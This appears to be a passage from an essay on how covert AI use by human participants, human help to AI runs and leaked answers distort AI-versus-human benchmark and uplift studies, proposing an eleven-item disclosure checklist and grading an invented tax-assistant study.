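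Data from inside companies lacks the same comparison. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that a line of code was as useful as before. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long engineers' AI-assisted work would have taken without AI, and treats its result as an upper bound on the time saved.

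The post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes an inexpensive compromise in which researchers estimate how long a task would take without AI, then time a person who has the latest tools. Nobody has to work without AI, so nobody refuses for that reason. But the result depends on how accurate the estimate is. In METR's transcript study, a language model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of people's own guesses, and an error of that size would make it impossible to tell a doubling of speed from no change.

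Whether AI is speeding up AI research is important enough that some randomised evidence still seems worth collecting. One option METR doesn't list is to forbid AI on a tenth of the tasks instead of half. Developers who submitted a 20-hour job would be much less likely to have to do it without AI, so they should withhold fewer such jobs. A trial split 90 to 10 needs about 2.8 times as many tasks as an evenly split one to be equally precise. Matching the follow-up's precision would therefore take more than 2,200 tasks, but developers would have to do only about 220 of them without AI, compared with about 400 in an even split.

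## What a study should report

METR could work out how refusals had distorted its follow-up trial because it had asked developers which tasks they were holding back. Most published comparisons don't give readers enough information to work out similar distortions. *HumanVQA* audited benchmarks for models that interpret images and found that 28 of the 49 reports with a human score left out the number of participants.

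The way people are tested can change whether models outscore them. *HumanVQA* tested people and 20 models on the same questions. Thirteen models outscored people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six outscored people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked. If the paper had reported "human accuracy" without the viewing time, it could have supported either the claim that most models outscore people or the claim that most do not.

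The audit recorded details such as screen size and time limits, but not whether people could use AI. *HumanVQA*'s list of what to report doesn't mention AI use either, although 133 of its 153 participants worked online. Cheating would be hard when an image appears for only 80 milliseconds, but anyone viewing it at their own pace could have photographed it for a chatbot. Comparing the online participants with the 20 who took the test in person would give a rough check for AI use.

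The review of 115 human baselines by Wei and colleagues covers a much wider range of tests. They drew on research in measurement theory and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, carry out and report baselines. They then turned these recommendations into a checklist, assessed the 115 studies against it and published the data. The checklist is probably most useful before a study begins, since nobody can now find out whether someone who answered test questions in 2023 used a chatbot.

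### What existing standards require

Medicine has had a common checklist for reporting randomised trials since 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items. Several of them suit uplift studies almost unchanged. Researchers must report how many people in each arm received the intended treatment, how many were lost or excluded and why, and who was counted in each analysis. A new item covers *concomitant care*, the other care that participants received during the trial. In an uplift study, the equivalent would be a control participant's use of a chatbot. But CONSORT is only for randomised trials, so it doesn't cover a human baseline with no second arm, and it has no item on how reliably researchers detect breaches.

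The best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers automated tests of models and leaves out uplift studies. It deals well with one common form of human help, adjusting a prompt until the model does better on the test questions. It advises evaluators to set aside a few questions for exploration, tune on roughly 70–80%, and keep 20–30% for the final score without looking at them while tuning. They should also document every change and keep full logs.

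The guide covers human baselines in much less detail. It recommends that they be validated and statistically robust, but an average from 500 people using chatbots could be statistically robust without measuring what people can do unaided. The guide also uses "contamination" to mean test-data leakage, so a developer could truthfully report "no contamination" even if half the human participants had cheated by using chatbots.

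For chemical and biological benchmarks, *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to describe what resources the human participants had. Developers must also report any problems they observed with participants following instructions, but those who didn't check for problems will have none to report. One of STREAM's model paragraphs describes 15 hypothetical experts who work remotely for up to eight hours with internet access but no AI, earn bonuses of up to $200 for high scores, and average 62%. It gives no method for enforcing the AI ban. If two of the experts had secretly used a chatbot and scored 90%, the other 13 would have averaged about 58%.

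STREAM is stricter about the AI side and requires developers to describe their prompts, tools and ways of choosing among answers. Another example paragraph describes taking the highest-scoring of five answers, then allowing up to three more attempts at questions with low scores. By the earlier calculation for picking the best of several runs, allowing up to eight attempts could raise a 20% success rate to about 83%. The procedure is reasonable for estimating how much harm a model could do, but it would be a poor way to decide whether the model beats experts who answer each question once.

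Developers don't yet follow even these rules consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. All three included several of the recommended details, but coverage was inconsistent and a few details appeared in none. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that company reports on uplift studies often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week.

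*Principles and Guidelines* has the most thorough guidance on covert AI use, but it was written for trials of people using AI, so it has little guidance on human help to an AI that is meant to work alone.

| Standard | Covert AI use | Human help to AI entries | Human answers in prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT 2025, by Hopewell and colleagues | Adherence and other care received, by arm. Omits detection errors | Only how staff delivered the treatment in a trial | Omitted, beyond describing the treatment well enough to repeat it |
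| Guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Omitted | Every prompt change, separate tuning questions, full logs | Logs would contain them, but no separate disclosure |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Permitted resources and any observed problems. Omits enforcement and detection errors | Prompts, tools, choice of answers, number of runs. Omits a record of who intervened | Example prompts where possible, but no separate disclosure |
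| *Principles and Guidelines* | Monitoring, analysis by assigned arm, exclusions. Omits detection errors | Omitted for an AI working alone | Shared prompts, but no separate disclosure |

### A minimum contamination statement

STREAM covers both sides of a comparison, but none of the four standards requires all the details readers need to judge contamination. The eleven items below would fit on a page or two. Some won't apply to every study (a human baseline has no AI arm, for instance), and researchers can mark those "not applicable".

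| Item | What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools | What each side could use, including AI search summaries | They can't otherwise tell a breach from permitted use |
| Dates of human data collection | First and last sessions, and the dates of the AI runs | A cheat in 2026 has a much better chatbot than one in 2023 |
| Enforcement | Instructions, blocking and supervision, and what participants could still get round | People break an unenforced rule more easily |
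| Detection method and error rate | The share of known AI users it catches, and of honest people it flags | They need both to estimate how many people really cheated |
| Breaches by arm | Suspected and admitted AI use, and people in the AI arm who never used AI | Both kinds of breach shrink the measured uplift |
| Exclusions | How many people, from which arm, why, and when the researchers wrote the rule | Excluding people can undo randomisation or remove the best honest participants |
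| Results with and without suspects | Both averages, with everyone included in a trial's main analysis | They can see how much depends on the detector |
| Refusals and dropouts | People who declined or left, and tasks they withheld, with reasons | These can distort a result even when everyone obeys the rules |
| Human actions during AI runs | Every hint, restart, prompt change or choice of answer, ideally with an interaction record | A score may belong to a person and a machine together |
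| Number of runs | All attempts, including abandoned ones, and the rule for choosing among them | The best of ten runs is a poor guide to the next one |
| Inputs containing human answers | Crowd forecasts, market prices or contestants' solutions that reached the system | The system may have copied them. Where there is a price, readers also need the score for copying it |

A finding of no breaches is informative only if the researchers explain how they looked for them. Suppose they check 60 people with a method that catches half of all cheats and never flags an honest person. If they find nobody, the true rate of cheating could still be almost 10%. Active Site's figure of four admissions is useful because Hong and colleagues also reported that 69 of the 76 control participants had answered the question. If researchers didn't check, they should say so, because readers may otherwise assume that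 nobody cheated.

### Grading an invented study

A company tests its tax assistant on 50 newly written questions. It randomly assigns 200 accountants to work either with the assistant or with the internet alone, and it also runs the assistant by itself. It then announces that the assistant "raises accountants' scores by 12 points" and "beats accountants working without AI, by 70% to 62%". Its contamination statement reads:

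> Control participants could use the internet but no generative AI, including search summaries. The AI arm could also use our assistant, but no other AI. Everyone worked at home between 2 and 20 March 2026. We lent participants laptops that blocked other AI services and recorded the screen, but we could not control their phones. Two reviewers watched every control recording for signs of copying. In a separate test, they caught 24 of 30 people whom we had told to use AI on a phone, and wrongly flagged 3 of 60 people working under supervision. We invited 240 accountants, and 40 refused because they might have to work without AI. Ten people later left the control arm, mostly out of frustration, and four left the AI arm for lack of time. Our reviewers flagged 18 of the 90 who finished in the control arm. Five of the 96 who finished in the AI arm never opened the assistant. We excluded nobody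 who finished. The control arm averaged 62% and the AI arm 74%, with a standard deviation of 15 points in each. Without the 18 flagged participants, the control arm averaged 59%. We ran the assistant alone three times from 2 to 4 April. It scored 61%, 65% and 70%, and we announced the third score. Before the third run, an engineer read the earlier answers and rewrote the prompt. In every run, the assistant's search tool found a post in which a participant had answered two of the questions. We know of no other human answers that reached the assistant.

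A reader can correct the uplift claim for participants who did not follow their assigned condition. The reviewers flagged 20% of the control arm, caught 80% of known users and wrongly flagged 5% of honest people. The corrected rate of covert use is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), which is also 20% because the missed users and false alarms cancel out. About 5% of the AI arm ignored the assistant, so the measured uplift of 12 points becomes 12/(1 − 0.20 − 0.05), or 16 points. The 95% interval is about 8 to 16 points before the correction and about 10 to 22 after it, not counting the uncertainty in the reviewers' error rates.

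The unequal dropout matters less. If the scores follow a bell curve, Lee's trimming method shifts the 12-point difference by about 2 points in either direction. The claim still holds, and 12 points probably understates the gain for the accountants who took part. The 40 who refused might have gained more or less.

The claim that the assistant beats accountants has much weaker support. The reader should set aside the 70% score, because the engineer had seen the assistant's answers to the same questions before rewriting the prompt. The other two runs average 63%, but the two leaked answers added up to 4 points, so the assistant might have averaged only 59% without them. Removing the estimated effect of covert AI use lowers the accountants' control average from 62% to about 59%. The assistant's lead is then between 0 and 4 points, and random variation among the accountants alone adds about 3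 points of uncertainty either way.

Covert AI use had inflated the accountants' score, and human help and leaked answers had inflated the assistant's. A reader who corrected only the accountants' score would have put the assistant's lead at 11 points.

Four grades are enough for most claims.

| Grade | When to give it |
|---|---|
| Robust | Plausible contamination would strengthen the claim, or is too small to overturn it |
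| Sensitive | The conclusion changes within the plausible range of contamination |
| Unsupported | Correcting for the reported breaches removes the result |
| Ungradable | The researchers report too little to tell |

The uplift claim is robust, but the claim of beating accountants is unsupported. If the company had published only its two headlines, readers could not have assessed either claim. The company could word the uplift claim more carefully by using the template for reporting results in *Principles and Guidelines*: "Among accountants willing to work without AI, assignment to the assistant raised scores on 50 tax questions by 12 points (95% interval 8 to 16), compared with internet access and some covert AI use."

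These grades are based only on the company's own account of what happened. *Principles and Guidelines* describes four levels of openness. At the first, researchers disclose what they did; at the second, they share their materials; at the third, an independent party verifies them; and at the fourth, others repeat the analysis or the study. The company has reached only the first level, so a cautious reader would want someone to check the recordings and run logs before relying on the result.

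### Cost, privacy, secrecy and cheating

Most of the statement takes little work to write, because researchers should already know how many people left and how many times they ran the model. Measuring the detector's error rate takes the most work, and in the invented study it required 90 extra people. Researchers running a small study could skip that measurement and report that they did.

*Principles and Guidelines* concedes that its full list will be demanding for some teams, and that nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research. It also argues against adopting only parts of the list, because the guidelines depend on one another. That is a good argument when designing a trial, but it applies less to disclosure, since knowing the number of runs helps a reader even if the study omits the error rate.

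Medicine offers some evidence that checklists improve reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials in which journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete information on 25 of 27 items. Those journals may have attracted more careful researchers, so the difference doesn't prove that the checklist was responsible.

A company that reports 18 suspected cheats may also look careless beside a rival that reports none because it never checked. Journals and regulators could reduce this disadvantage by requiring everyone to include the statement and treating claims without one as impossible to grade.

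Privacy is seldom a reason to withhold the totals, but it can be when groups are very small. If one of five colleagues in a control arm used AI, the other four may be able to guess who. In that case, the researchers could give the exact figure to an auditor and publish only a broad range. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends telling participants about logging and letting them consent separately to different uses of their data. A participant could then let an auditor watch a screen recording without agreeing to its publication.

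Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested an amnesty after the study, so that participants could admit to breaches without penalty and researchers could exclude their data. This should encourage honesty, but in a randomised trial it is better to keep those participants in the main analysis and use their admissions to estimate covert AI use.

Companies have a stronger case for keeping prompts and scaffolds secret. But a company can withhold a prompt and still disclose that an engineer changed it twice, and the number of runs reveals little about how a system works. When details could help someone misuse a model, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends showing them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and publishing a statement from that party. The same arrangement would suit commercial secrets.

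A confidential audit is much more useful if the auditor chooses what to inspect. A company that hands over three logs may have left out seven failed runs, so the auditor should start from the computing or billing records and select logs from the complete list. The published statement should then cover what the auditor saw, who paid for the audit, and anything the auditor couldn't confirm. This kind of audit would probably reveal an unreported run, but not a hint that one engineer gave another in conversation.

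Publishing a detection method can also help later participants cheat. If they know that researchers flag pasted answers, they can retype them instead. Researchers can publish the type of method and its error rates but leave the exact thresholds and hidden instructions with an auditor until these are no longer in use. They should give the auditor the full rule before collecting data. Outsiders could still test a secret detector by submitting sessions in which they know whether the person used AI, which would have answered part of Westwood's objection to Prolific's tool. Supervised rooms avoid this problem because participants gain little from knowing in advance that staff will collect their phones.
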